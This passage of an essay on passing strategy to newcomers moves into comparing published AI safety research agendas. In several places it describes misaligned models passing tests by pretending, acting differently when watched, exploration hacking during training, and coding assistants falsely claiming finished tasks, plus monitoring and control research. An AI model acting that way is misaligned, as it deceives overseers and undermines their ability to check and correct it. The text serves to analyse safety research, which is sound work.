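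A replacement should also contain something the leader could fail at. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken its safety goals merely because it can't achieve them, and it keeps old versions of the goals online for anyone to compare. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least 200 employees receive the full risk reports. The full reports were meant for all staff with regular clearance until July 2026, when Anthropic changed this, citing secrecy and the company's growth.

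Finally, even when a change is justified, people may have lost something by relying on the old promise. Suppose the software firm runs short of cash and the founder decides to take the clinic contract after all. The founder should tell the staff before signing, show them the bank balance, and say when the firm will return to hospitals. The salespeople who turned clinics away in the spring should also get the commission they gave up, even though this is when the firm can least afford it.

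## Bringing new people into the shared understanding

When the founder of the software firm turns down the clinics' $200,000, everyone on the staff that week learns something about the founder. Someone who joins in June has only a memo about hospitals. In a growing organization, people who joined after such a decision soon make up a large share of the staff.

### How quickly a team becomes new

A team of 40 that loses 4 people in a year and hires 20 ends the year with 56, of whom 36% are newcomers. If it loses 4 and still doubles to 80, it has to hire 44, and 55% of the team are newcomers. If every newcomer needs two hours a week with someone experienced, each of the 36 people who stayed spends about an hour a week teaching in the first case and nearly two and a half in the second.

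Google DeepMind's AGI safety team nearly doubled between the start of 2023 and mid-2024, so almost half of its members were new even if nobody left. If 10% left in 2023 and another 10% left by mid-2024, 81% of the original members would have remained, and newcomers would have made up 57% of the team.

Turnover can also fill a team with new people, even if the team isn't growing. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) studied young technology firms in Silicon Valley, where an average of 13% of employees left each year. At that rate, 57% of a team would remain after four years, and at twice that rate, fewer than 30% would.

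### Hiring, learning and leaving

Harrison and Carroll used computer simulations to study how an organization's culture changes as people come and go. Their model consists of hiring, socialization (the process by which newcomers pick up the culture) and turnover. They found that these flows of people play a central role in the culture.

A much simpler model shows why. Suppose each person has a score from 0 to 1 for understanding the team's strategy, such as the share of scenario-test answers that match the leader's. Newcomers arrive with a score of s. Each year a fraction d of the team leaves, those who stay close a fraction r of the gap between their score and 1, and the team grows by a fraction g. If all the hires arrive at the end of the year, the average score settles at

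[(1 − d)r × 1 + (g + d) × s] / [(1 − d)r + (g + d)]

This is a weighted average of full understanding and a newcomer's understanding. Learning moves the team's score towards 1, and hiring moves it back towards s. The table assumes that 10% of the team leaves each year. In the basic case, newcomers score 0.5 and people close half the gap to full understanding in a year. Each of the other two columns raises one of these numbers to 0.7.

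| Growth per year | Basic case | Newcomers arrive with 0.7 | People close 70% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Hiring people who already understand the strategy seems to help more than teaching it, especially when growth is fast, but this depends on when people arrive. If all the hires start in January and have a full year to learn, better teaching gives 0.93 at 40% growth and better selection gives 0.92. A fast-growing team therefore gains a lot from teaching newcomers in their first weeks instead of leaving them to learn the strategy on their own.

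The model also assumes that newcomers learn equally well from whoever is around, which is doubtful. Carroll and Harrison's *The dynamics of cultural influence networks* has every member influence every other, with a strength that depends on how similar the two are. A newcomer in the team that doubled has 43 fellow newcomers and 36 experienced colleagues. If she talks to people at random, 54% of her conversations are with other newcomers. If she is twice as likely to talk to any given newcomer as to any given experienced colleague, the figure is 70%, and she could spend a year absorbing other newcomers' guesses.

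Putting all the new hires on one new project can make it easier for them to form a separate understanding. Spreading them among experienced colleagues makes this less likely, though it takes up those colleagues' time. Weber's growing groups also nearly always added one person at a time.

### The first day

Many companies begin by telling new employees why they should be proud to work there. Cable, Gino and Staats (2013), in *Breaking Them in or Eliciting Their Best?*, tested this approach at Wipro, an Indian company whose call centres serve other firms' customers. Over three months they assigned 605 new employees, in batches that trained together, to one of three kinds of induction. The control group of 408 had the usual skills training.

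Another 101 had the same training plus an hour about the company. A senior leader and a star employee explained Wipro's values and why it was outstanding, and the newcomers wrote down and discussed what made them proud to join. They also got sweatshirts with the company's name. The remaining 96 had an extra hour about themselves. A leader talked about the chances Wipro would give them to be themselves. They worked through a survival puzzle, wrote about a time when they had been at their best and how they could repeat it in this job, and introduced themselves to their future colleagues in those terms. Their sweatshirts had their own names.

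About seven months after the first new hires joined, 55% of the employees had left. Compared with the group that had talked about themselves, turnover was 27% higher in the company-pride group and 47% higher in the control group, which had only the usual training. That works out to roughly 40% leaving after the personal session, 51% after the company session and 59% after the usual training. After adjusting for differences such as age and experience, the researchers could not distinguish turnover after the company session from turnover after the usual training alone.

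Customers also rated their calls with 97 of the employees. The average score was 61%, and the control group scored about 10 points lower than the group that had talked about themselves. The company-pride group scored in between, and its differences from the other two groups could have been due to chance.

These results are weaker evidence than a sample of 605 people would suggest. Batches had 15 to 25 members, so the 96 people in the personal session probably came from about five batches, and one popular trainer could have influenced a whole batch. Of the 101 people in the company session, 43 served a customer that nobody else in the experiment served, although the result held when the researchers left them out. The result was similar in a laboratory version with 175 students, where 74% of those who had written about themselves came back for a second day's work, compared with 54% after a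 session about the research lab and 55% of the control group. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation into data in her other papers. She denies wrongdoing, but this is another reason to want an independent replication.

Wipro's company session taught pride in the company, and the study didn't test whether it helped employees make better decisions. The study is evidence against relying on a welcome speech, but it can't show whether teaching newcomers the strategy works. A founder can ask newcomers about their strengths and teach them the strategy on the same morning. A new engineer might describe the work she does best, read about the clinic contract that the founder refused, and say which of the hospitals' problems she would like to work on.

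A scenario test in the first month would show what a new employee has understood. Newcomers are also useful for testing the document itself, because they have only the text, while longtime employees fill its gaps from memory, often without noticing. If five recruits in a row misread the same sentence, the founder should assume the sentence is at fault.

### What survives when people change

Some of what a firm does survives a nearly complete change of staff. In *Set in Stone*, Li, Liu and colleagues measured the culture of 6,917 listed companies from 2002 to 2021. They used software to score how much executives and analysts talked about innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork in the question sessions of earnings calls. The top quarter of firms began 14.2 points above the bottom quarter, and ten years later the gap was still 8.1 points.

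They then divided the variation that their model explained between firms and chief executives. Lasting differences between firms accounted for 86% of it, and differences between chief executives for 13%. In a smaller sample of companies that had employed a chief executive who also ran another firm in the sample, the figures were 95% and 1%. A firm's score when it went public predicted its later scores, even in years when no founder was chief executive or on the board, though the influence faded somewhat in those years.

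Departures seem to be part of the explanation. Employees whose values were further from their firm's were more likely to leave, and chief executives who fitted badly were more likely to leave within three years. The researchers had to estimate people's values from their own or their family's country of origin, which is a crude guide to any individual.

The score measures what people discuss on calls with investors, so it doesn't show that newcomers will absorb the culture without much help. A company can talk about teamwork for twenty years while its product and sales teams pursue different customers. The firms were also typically nine years old when they went public, so the data mostly miss the years in which a start-up repeatedly doubles in size. Bad habits persist too. Li and colleagues mention Uber, whose new chief executive admitted after a year that changing its aggressive culture was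 taking much longer than he had hoped.

Leaders can disrupt what newcomers would otherwise inherit. Baron and colleagues asked founders what model they had in mind for their firm when they started it, and asked the current chief executives about theirs. The answers covered why employees would stay (affection for the firm, interesting work or money), how the firm would control the work, and whether it would hire for skills, potential or fit with the culture. They then compared changes in the model with turnover at about a hundred firms between 1991 and 1995.

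The more the model had changed, the more people left. The paper reports that annual turnover was 3.9 percentage points higher in firms that had changed all three parts than in firms that had changed none, but this seems to be a mistake. The researchers analysed the square root of turnover, and they squared the difference between two square roots instead of squaring each one and then subtracting. The published coefficients imply that typical turnover rises from about 7% to about 21%.

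The extra departures were mostly among the longest-serving employees, who were best able to teach newcomers, and firms with higher turnover then grew their revenue more slowly. The researchers could not date the changes, so some firms may have changed their model because people were already leaving. Founders also described their intentions from memory, years later.

Firms that started with formal rules and kept them had lower turnover than most, which surprised the researchers because Silicon Valley's engineers were supposed to hate bureaucracy. They guess that these founders expected to grow and hired people who could cope with a larger firm. A founder can do something similar by telling the tenth employee what will probably be different when there are a hundred.

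### Anthropic's fortnightly talks

Anthropic is a useful example of a company trying to pass on its mission while growing fast, though nobody has published a measurement of whether its methods work. In February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on the company's culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*). Anthropic had about 2,500 employees by then. If he worked 50 hours a week and spent 20 of them talking to employees one at a time, each would get about 29 seconds a week.

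Instead he speaks to the whole company every two weeks. He brings a three- or four-page document and talks for an hour about topics like product strategy, geopolitics and the rest of the AI industry. He says a large fraction of the company attends, in person or online. He also answers questions and writes about the company on an internal chat channel. He tries to speak plainly and admit problems, so that employees come to expect the truth from him.

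There are good reasons to think this helps. Everyone hears the same account and can see that many others are hearing it, so its content comes closer to being common knowledge than a memo's does. Newcomers hear the leader reason about this fortnight's problems instead of reading his conclusions about last year's. Repetition probably matters too, since the retail chain's chief executive had to remind his managers of his request for it to keep having an effect. An hour a fortnight takes up only a little over 1% of an employee's working time.

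But Amodei is judging his own talks when he says that Anthropic has done "an extraordinarily good job" of holding the company together. Anthropic could learn more by giving the same few scenarios to employees who regularly attend his talks and to those who rarely do, though people may attend because they already agree, and the two groups would differ in other ways. It would be better to compare recruits who have just joined with recruits who start a few months later.

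### Asking candidates about money

Anthropic also screens job candidates for fit with its mission. Axios' *Scoop*, which relies largely on anonymous sources, reports that every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated by colleagues. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a milder version about safety and revenue. Interviewers have suggested questions but no script, and they ask about a moral dilemma the candidate has faced. Two former employees said the money question was added later, and a source said Amodei had wondered whether some newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

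The question makes sense for a company whose shares could make its staff rich, because no memo will win over an employee who would fight any costly safety decision. But a candidate loses nothing by giving the answer the interviewer wants, and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching. Suppose that 60% of candidates would really accept the loss, that 90% of them say so, and that 70% of the rest say so too. A candidate who gives the right answer is then 66% likely to mean it, only slightly more than the 60% before the interview. One person wrote online that they had honestly said no, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like it. If so, the question may have screened out candid candidates.

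The question about a past quandary is probably more useful, because a candidate has to describe what they did and an interviewer can ask for details. Neither question shows whether the candidate would interpret the company's strategy the way colleagues do. An applicant could be willing to lose everything for safety and still think that Anthropic has the wrong threat model.

### Hiring for agreement

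A research group can go further and hire only people who share its threat model. This makes coordination easier, but the group may be slower to notice when it is wrong. Suppose a plan has a flaw that each researcher has a 20% chance of spotting. If ten researchers think independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will spot it. If they think so alike that ten are only as good as three independent ones, the chance falls to 49%.

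The risk is larger in AI safety than in a call centre, because researchers get little early feedback about which threat models are right. Li and colleagues draw on a study of how national cultures evolved between the years 500 and 1900. It found that traditions lasted where the climate was stable across generations and weakened where it varied. In a field that changes every few months, what earlier members learned may be out of date by the time newcomers have mastered it.

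A common view is that a team can select for a shared aim and way of working without requiring shared conclusions. In an early 2025 post, Google DeepMind's safety team told applicants that it wanted people who understood the basic case for the work and could reason about AI systems that did not exist yet. In the team's example, an interviewer asks whether an AI assistant that learned about its own training would try to manipulate it. The question has no correct answer, and the interviewer wants to see how the candidate handles the confusion. The team also said that any member could raise an objection and others would listen.

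This is a good distinction, and it would be hard to run a research team without it. But the team's description of its culture is still an advertisement, and permission to object does little if everyone already agrees. Interviewers may also find it easier to see good reasoning in a candidate who reaches the same conclusion they did.

Another reply is that disagreement can exist between teams instead of within them. One team can bet on reading a model's reasoning and another on training methods, each with members who believe in the bet, and others in the field learn from both. Farquhar and Shah openly describe how their team differs from others, which helps candidates choose a team whose bet they believe in. But this requires the teams to differ, and they may not if they recruit from the same training programmes and from each other. Even if they do differ, a company still lacks internal disagreement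 if the dissenters all work for its rivals.

A lead can check for the problem by listing the projects the team has dropped or changed in the past year because someone hired that year objected. If there are none, the newcomers may have had nothing to object to, or the interviews may have screened out everyone who would have objected. Asking each newcomer after three months what the team is getting wrong would help show which is true. By then they know enough to have a view, and most still remember what seemed odd when they arrived.

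## Judging a published safety agenda as a guide to researchers' choices

Many AI safety teams publish their agendas, so a researcher can often find out what a team is getting wrong before she joins it. She can also ask how much the agenda would help her afterward. An agenda guides choices if two people who have read it would pick compatible projects without consulting its authors. Most agendas also serve other aims, and three from 2025 show how much those aims affect the text.

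Google DeepMind's safety agenda is by far the longest. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) take more than a hundred pages to explain how the company hopes to keep AI from severely harming humanity.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI and funds work on reducing them. In May 2025 it published *Our Research Agenda*, which covers the whole institute. A day later its alignment team, which works on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, posted a shorter, more specific one, UK AISI's *Alignment Team: Research Agenda*.

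Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* dates from January 2025. Anthropic's newer documents fit the comparison less well. Its 2026 safety goals concern company matters such as isolated computer networks and a roadmap for policymakers, and its other agenda covers social questions such as how AI spreads through the economy (Anthropic, 2026).

### Six questions for each agenda

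The same six questions are useful for all three. Does each document state a purpose and an end state, name what will not be pursued, rank its priorities, define its terms, explain what to do if an assumption fails, and identify who decides?

| Question | Shah and colleagues | UK AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and end state | Purpose yes: "building AGI that avoids severe harm". The end state is loose because the threshold for severe harm is open. | Both, broadly: "robust evidence that human-level AI systems are aligned" | Purpose only: to "stimulate more work in these areas" |
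| What they will not pursue | Yes, with reasons: "these risks are out of scope of this paper" | Hardly: "This isn't to say that only theoretical work is needed" | No. Many topics are ones they "don't have the capacity to invest in", but the introduction doesn't identify them. |
| Ranking | Partly: "we focus primarily on mitigations that can easily be applied" | Partly: honesty is "useful as a first step", but the list of problems has no order | No: "more of a tasting menu" |
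| Definitions | Yes. In misalignment, an AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". | Partly. One open problem is to "develop formalisations of 'honesty'". | Yes, for the main topics, such as "oversight mechanisms that scale with the intelligence of the systems" |
| If an assumption fails | Yes, in general terms: "we will need to fundamentally reconsider our approach" | For some steps: "An alternative is learning theory" | No common assumption, only "some interesting open problems in the field" |
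| Who decides | Society decides which harms are severe. The introduction and conclusion name nobody who chooses projects. | No, though "both theoretical and empirical proposals are welcomed" | No, only who wrote the entries: "Alignment Science team members" |

Google DeepMind's agenda would guide a new researcher best, mainly because Shah and colleagues explain which risks they leave out and why. They divide the risks into four areas. In misuse, a user deliberately does harm with an AI system. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend. In a mistake, the system does harm without knowing it. Structural risks arise when many people, organizations or AI systems interact and no single one of them could have prevented the harm. The agenda covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should handle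 mistakes about as well as it handles human ones, and that structural risks often require new norms or institutions, which a single company can't easily create.

The definitions help a reader decide cases that the list of exclusions doesn't settle. Suppose a new team member wants to fix a lending system that rejects more applicants from minority groups. Shah and colleagues count this bias as misalignment because its cause lies in the model or its training. But they also say that a harm which happens regularly is not severe, so the project is probably outside the agenda. The definition of severe harm is less useful for rarer events. If she wants to study an attack that could close one city's hospitals for a week, she can't tell whether the harm is severe enough. They deliberately left that threshold to society, which is a reasonable view of who should judge public risk but doesn't help her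 choose a project.

### When an assumption fails

Shah and colleagues list five assumptions about how AI will develop and explain what follows from each. For example, they find it plausible that very powerful systems will exist by 2030, so they favour methods that developers could quickly add to current training. They also assume that AI will keep improving through more computation, more data and better learning algorithms. If that progress stalls, much of the team's research will matter less, but so will the danger it was meant to prevent. If a different kind of AI takes over, many of the plans will no longer fit.

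This is more than most strategy memos offer. But a researcher also needs to know when an assumption has failed, and the agenda is vaguer about that. It postpones work on "goal drift", in which a system's aims change as it learns new ideas while working. One reason was that AI systems were poor at picking up new skills from a few examples, an ability tested by a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. The agenda recommends continuing to watch this ability but doesn't name a score that should bring goal drift back into scope. The best AI systems now solve nearly all of the original puzzles, though the newer puzzles are harder and the agenda gave other reasons for waiting. A researcher joining the team now can't tell from the agenda whether she may start on goal drift.

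AISI's alignment team instead aims for mathematical proofs that a training process will produce a system with a certain property, given enough resources such as good human data and training time. The team thinks that experiments on present models may be too weak to show that future ones are safe, and that a complete formal proof of safety may be too hard. A mathematician choosing between the two teams can see from the agendas where her work would be central and why. The teams' work does overlap, however. Prover-estimator debate, the method AISI uses as its main example, is also among the publications that Shah and Farquhar list for their own team.

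### Ranking an unranked list

In debate, developers train an AI system by having copies of it argue in front of a judge, hoping that the honest side wins. AISI's team argues for debate with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. It makes four claims: the system has learned to play the debate game well, the game rewards correct answers, the system's behaviour will stay similar after release, and being right most of the time is safe enough. Each claim that nobody can yet support becomes a research problem.

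This is a good way to find problems, but it doesn't yet help researchers choose among them. AISI's team lists seven empirical and seven theoretical problems, and warns that researchers who can't tell which problem is most critical tend to choose the most elegant or the easiest one. A reader of the team's list could make the same mistake.

Rough probabilities would help. Suppose three of the four claims each have a 95% chance of being true and the other has a 50% chance. If the claims are independent, the whole argument has about a 43% chance of holding (0.95³ × 0.5). Making one of the strong claims certain would increase that to only 45%, while raising the weak claim to 70% would increase it to 60%. The probabilities would be guesses, but people who disagreed about them would be debating which problem matters most.

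The word "honesty" needs the same care. AISI's team chose to begin with honesty partly because it is relatively easy to define precisely, but the team also lists a formal definition as an open problem and notes that debate currently rewards correct answers rather than honesty. Because an honest system can be wrong, a new researcher who improves the share of correct answers may believe she has made the system more honest when she has only made it better informed.

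### A menu is not a plan

Anthropic's text does worst in the table, but it was not meant to direct anybody. Team members were asked to describe problems they considered important, and the text groups their answers by topic. It is explicitly not a list of what the team works on. It is for outside researchers who want to know what an AI developer would find useful. The risk is that a new employee or a journalist takes it for the company's plan.

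A broad list can still guide people if it comes with the reason for its breadth. In 2023, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* said the company wanted its research to cover many scenarios, from ones where safety turns out to be easy to ones where it is extremely difficult. Knowing this, a researcher can draw conclusions that the list alone would not support. For example, if nine of ten colleagues are working on methods that would succeed only in the easy scenarios, the next project should probably assume a hard one.

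None of the three texts explains how a team settles a dispute about whether a project fits. Shah's job advertisement from early 2025 is much more helpful, since it says members have to convince him that a project could do some good.

### Rewriting one paragraph as an intent statement

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. In their opening summary, Shah and colleagues write that a system should be easier to make safe the better people understand it. They suggest that interpretability could help researchers catch a misaligned model that passes their tests by pretending, check whether a model's explanation of an answer reflects its actual reasoning, or give more information to the people overseeing it. They add that interpretability cannot yet do these things, so "we still need significant investment in 'basic science'".

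This is a fair description of the field. Rewritten as a commander's intent, it might read:

"Before release, somebody has to decide whether a model is safe or only behaves well because it recognizes the test. We study the inside of models to give that person evidence they can't get by watching the model's behaviour. We succeed when the evidence is good enough to stop a release and holds up after a colleague has tried to fool our tools. If a simpler method answers the question as well, use it. If you have to choose, answer one important question reliably rather than give hints about many."

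The purpose and the last sentence are based on a much later passage in the agenda, where the authors guess that interpretability will be most valuable when it is reliable enough to support a decision about release. The sentence about simpler methods is an addition.

In one unforeseen situation, a new researcher has spent four months building a detector that reads a coding assistant's internal signals to spot false claims that it has finished a task. A colleague then finds that a second AI model catches just as many by reading the assistant's written log.

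- Under the original paragraph, she would probably carry on. The detector adds to what people know about models, and basic science needs investment.
- Under the intent statement, she should use the colleague's method for this task and look for cases in which the log would reveal nothing, such as a model that plans a deception without writing any of it down.

In another case, a new model does part of its reasoning in a form nobody can read, and the company wants to release it in six weeks. She has time for one of two projects. A broad scanner would flag hundreds of suspicious signals, many of them false alarms. A narrow study would test whether the model behaves differently when its input suggests that people are watching.

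- Under the original paragraph, either project is fine. Checking written explanations is of little use for reasoning the model never writes down, but catching a pretender and informing overseers are still worthwhile, and nothing in the paragraph ranks them.
- Under the intent statement, she should do the narrow study and ask a colleague to try to fool it.

Rewriting the agenda as an intent statement has drawbacks. If a researcher notices a strange pattern in a small model that nobody plans to release, the original agenda supports following it up, but the intent statement gives her no reason to. A lead who wants some research of this kind would have to add a sentence to the statement, perhaps allowing everyone a day a week to investigate things they can't explain.

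The end state may also be too far away. Shah and colleagues compare seven interpretability techniques and rate the confidence they give as low for five, medium for two and high for none. A researcher who took the intent literally in 2025 could not have met it with any of these techniques. The lead should therefore add a nearer aim, such as evidence good enough to make a release team run another test.

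Someone who read the whole agenda carefully could have worked out some of this without the rewrite. Its interpretability chapter explains, for example, that rough evidence is enough to find possible causes of a failure but not to clear a model for release. But that chapter begins on page 92, and a new researcher with six weeks is more likely to act on what she remembers than to look it up.

### What a public text can do

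A public agenda gives people who have never met some common terms, though fewer than one might expect. Anthropic and AISI write about "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. Google DeepMind calls much the same research "amplified oversight". A widely read international report on AI safety treats loss of control as a category of risk, while Shah and colleagues divide it among misuse, misalignment and structural risks because they group risks by how to address them. Their reason is sensible, but two researchers who have read different documents might take some time to realize that they agree.

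Public texts also attract recruits. UK AISI announces openings for research scientists and engineers in the middle of an article about its technical approach. Anthropic invites readers of its 2026 agenda to apply for a four-month paid fellowship to work on the questions in it.

The most valuable thing a public agenda can do is let outsiders take over part of the work. AISI's team describes a problem called "eliciting bad contexts", which is finding the inputs that make a model behave badly. Interpretability researchers can work on that without decoding the entire model, while debate researchers assume it will be solved and carry on with their own part. This works only if both groups understand the solution in the same way, just as the two software teams in the earlier example each need to know which customer the other is building for. The definition of the problem therefore matters more than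 enthusiasm for it.

AISI also funds research on its questions. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000. Grant holders can also get computing power and discuss ideas with an AISI researcher. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives applicants the aims as two questions: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and how to build systems that don't try. UK AISI also told applicants they could look for ideas in the lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, another safety research group, so all three agendas can feed into one programme.

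The money matters because a list alone spreads people unevenly. Suppose 14 research groups each pick one of AISI's 14 problems at random. The chance that nobody picks a given problem is (13/14)¹⁴ ≈ 35%, so on average about five problems will have no one working on them, while several groups duplicate each other's work. If everybody prefers the same few problems, even more will be neglected. Some duplication is useful, since two groups can check each other's results. But a funder who sees all the applications can tell which problems nobody has chosen, which a group with only the list cannot.

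A public text, unlike an internal memo, can also reach rivals. Many advanced models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers can monitor it for signs of trouble. Shah and Farquhar's team joined several other organizations in a position paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability. The team believes its work helped turn a common view, that written reasoning is too unreliable to be worth using, into a tentative agreement across the industry that it matters. The team is judging its own influence, and models' usefulness may have changed minds too.

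### What a public text usually leaves out

A researcher choosing a project also wants to know how much computing power she can use, who will work with her, and whether anyone has already tried the idea. Public agendas rarely help with these questions. Shah and colleagues call for significant investment in interpretability but don't give an amount, and OpenAI's experience with its 20% pledge suggests why a company might avoid naming one. Anthropic's researchers admit that they can't work on many of the topics they list, so a reader who picks one could be the only person working on it or could be competing with Anthropic's team.

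The most serious omission from a published agenda is unpublished results. Shah and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that most of their oversight team's effort goes into experiments on debate, and that this work was not yet public. An outsider who read the 2025 agenda and spent a year on similar experiments might have repeated them. If the team had already found that an approach fails, she would have worked without knowing that, and her results would have added little to what the team knew. Shah and Farquhar's team has advised more than 70 outside pieces of work in two years, so a short conversation can prevent some of this waste, but only for people who know whom to ask.

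Some secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic thinks researchers should test models' knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons in secure laboratories, together with governments. Details of how a company monitors its systems could help someone evade the monitoring. A company may also withhold results because they would help a rival or embarrass it, and outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies.

AISI's fund is a little more open about who is involved. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), a British government announcement, names members of the fund's advisory board, including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and a scientist from Google DeepMind. An applicant can look up the advisers' views, but the advisers don't necessarily make the decisions.

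A team can supplement its public agenda with a private page for its members. The page could list who is working on each item, how much computing power the item has until the next review, which approaches have failed, and who settles disputes. It would need updating about once a month, while the agenda might last a year. Without the page, newcomers have to learn these facts through conversations, which a fast-growing team has little time for.

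### Whether agendas change what researchers do

A clear agenda can still have no effect on anybody's work. Most of the testimony about whether agendas guide researchers comes from people with a stake in the answer, such as Shah and Farquhar, who think their documents helped organize their own team.

One commenter on AISI's post didn't expect debate to work, but was glad that the exercise had still produced problems worth solving for other reasons. This is a good sign, because an agenda that helps only people who accept its main bet will lose most of its value if the bet fails.

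In a reply that appears to come from AISI's own team, the writer said that writing out the argument had changed their view of "exploration hacking", in which a model deliberately avoids trying some behaviour during training so that training can't reinforce it. The writer now thought it might be a larger part of the whole difficulty than they had believed, and was encouraged because it might be solvable. A lead who hires someone else to draft the agenda would miss this chance to revise their own views.

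Outside AISI, *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, part of a survey of the field, credits an agenda on emergent misalignment with quickly leading to a stream of new work. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other ways. The survey lists 17 papers on the subject. However, the discovery was surprising enough to attract researchers, and some of them would probably have written the same papers without a published list of questions.

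Researchers' choices can also shape an agenda. The Alignment Project chose its research areas partly because its organizers thought other safety researchers underrated them. An agenda that lists topics already about to become popular will seem influential. The agenda, or the grants that came with it, is a more likely cause when researchers move to topics that were unpopular.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed the safety research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A review like this can show whether a company's publications match its agenda, but not which came first. Authors often write an agenda around projects already under way, so a close match may only mean that they described their own work accurately.

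A funder or fellowship programme could test the agenda's effect quite cheaply, much as a founder can test a memo. It could ask forty new researchers to rank the same ten project proposals, with half of the researchers, chosen at random, reading the agenda first, and then compare the rankings with the authors' own. It should also check a year later which projects the researchers worked on, since a researcher may rank one project first and then choose another that her supervisor has money for.

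## Revising an agenda when the research changes

Researchers also stop following an agenda when it is out of date, which can happen in less than a year in AI safety because the systems they study change so quickly. Without revisions, people end up working from an outdated plan, but a lead who revises it every few weeks teaches them not to rely on it.

### What to settle before anything changes

A lead can start by separating the parts of the agenda that should last from those that will probably change. The purpose, threat model and definitions should hold for years, while the methods and priorities may need changing every few months.

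A little arithmetic shows why one schedule won't suit both. Suppose each revision costs a team C months of its time in replanning and abandoned work. Each month after a revision, a further share a of the team's work goes to things that a fresh plan would have dropped. If the team revises every T months, the average share of its time it loses is

C/T + aT/2

which is smallest when T = √(2C/a). Suppose new methods and priorities cost half a month and the plan goes stale by 2% a month. The best interval is then about seven months, and the team loses 14% of its time. It would lose 27% if it revised every two months and 26% if it revised every two years, but no more than 17% at any interval between four months and a year. So the exact date hardly matters if the team avoids the extremes.

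Changing the purpose or the threat model might set a team back six months, because some people would have to retrain or leave. If those parts go stale by only 0.5% a month, the best interval between revisions is about four years. These numbers are invented, but a team that revises its whole agenda at once will almost certainly revise the threat model too often or the methods too rarely.

The lead should also write down what evidence would change each part of the agenda. The researcher whose detector uses a coding assistant's internal signals to find false claims could have worked from notes like these.

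| Part | Entry | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Give the people who approve releases evidence they can't get by watching the model. | Somebody outside the company takes over the decision. |
| Threat model | A model hides aims that its developers never intended. | Careful attempts to produce such hiding keep failing as models become more capable. |
| Method | Detect false claims from the model's internal signals. | On 30 June, reading the written log catches as many false claims on tasks the team hasn't used before. |
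| Priority | Three of the five team members work on coding assistants. | Another kind of assistant causes more of the serious incidents for two quarters. |

The date in the third row makes it less likely that the detector wins by luck. Suppose the detector is no better than reading the log but wins one comparison in five by chance. If the team repeats the comparison every month until the detector wins, the chance of a win within six months is 74%, compared with 20% for a single comparison on a date chosen beforehand.

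Each version needs a date and a sentence or two on what changed and why. If nothing changed, "reviewed on 1 July, no changes" is still useful, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the lead has reconsidered the plan or forgotten it.

Finally, the lead has to tell people what to stop doing, which agendas often leave out. Suppose a normal project takes a year and is worth 100 points, or about 8 a month, and a revision cuts the value of an unfinished project to 40. If the project has two months left, finishing it earns 20 points a month, more than a new project would, so the researcher should finish it. If it has ten months left, finishing earns only 4 a month, so she should drop it and start a new one. The two options are equal at about five months, so "finish anything that will be done within five months and drop the rest" is often a better instruction than "stop now".

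### Google DeepMind's move towards production

In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar wrote that their team's 2025 agenda "remains the best place to read our overarching vision", and that the team had come to focus more on getting its work into the AI systems that people use.

The team used to avoid working on the current safety priorities of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, because that work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Its Deep Alignment group now looks for methods that are likely to work on future systems too and puts them into Gemini. Shah and Farquhar give three reasons for the change. Today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will greatly speed up AI research for progress to carry over. Choices made now may affect how later models turn out. And if AI advances very quickly, a near-future Gemini model could be doing the research.

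The change also fits Shah's comment to Wiblin in December 2025 that putting safety work into practice inside a company is harder than deciding what work to do.

This is a good way to explain a revision, because readers learn why the team had excluded the work and why the exclusion no longer holds. The best argument against the change is still the team's old one, that much of the effort may not transfer if the systems that speed up AI research work very differently from Gemini. The team could prepare for this by deciding now what would count as failure, such as a method that works on one generation of Gemini but has to be rebuilt for each of the next two.

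The team added a separate roadmap for AI control, which aims to limit the harm a system can do even if it is misaligned. Nobody withdrew the 2025 agenda, and Shah and Farquhar don't mention a revised version. In 2024 the team did much of the work on severe risks itself, but that work has since spread to many other teams at Google. When Google DeepMind was hiring in July 2026, it told applicants that the team's thinking about research had mostly not changed since 2025.

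The old text has lasted partly because it already favoured methods that developers could quickly add to current training. But someone who reads only that text won't learn that the team has lifted its ban on everyday Gemini problems. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an independent listing of the company's safety work, still names the 2025 paper as the company's public agenda. A dated page at the front listing what has changed since would take an afternoon to write.

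### Giving up on complete reverse-engineering

The interpretability researchers on the same team changed their aim as well as their methods. They had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, so that people could understand everything a model computes. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that they would instead work on the problems that mattered most for making advanced AI go well and suited their skills. Neel Nanda, who leads the group, told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the original vision was probably dead.

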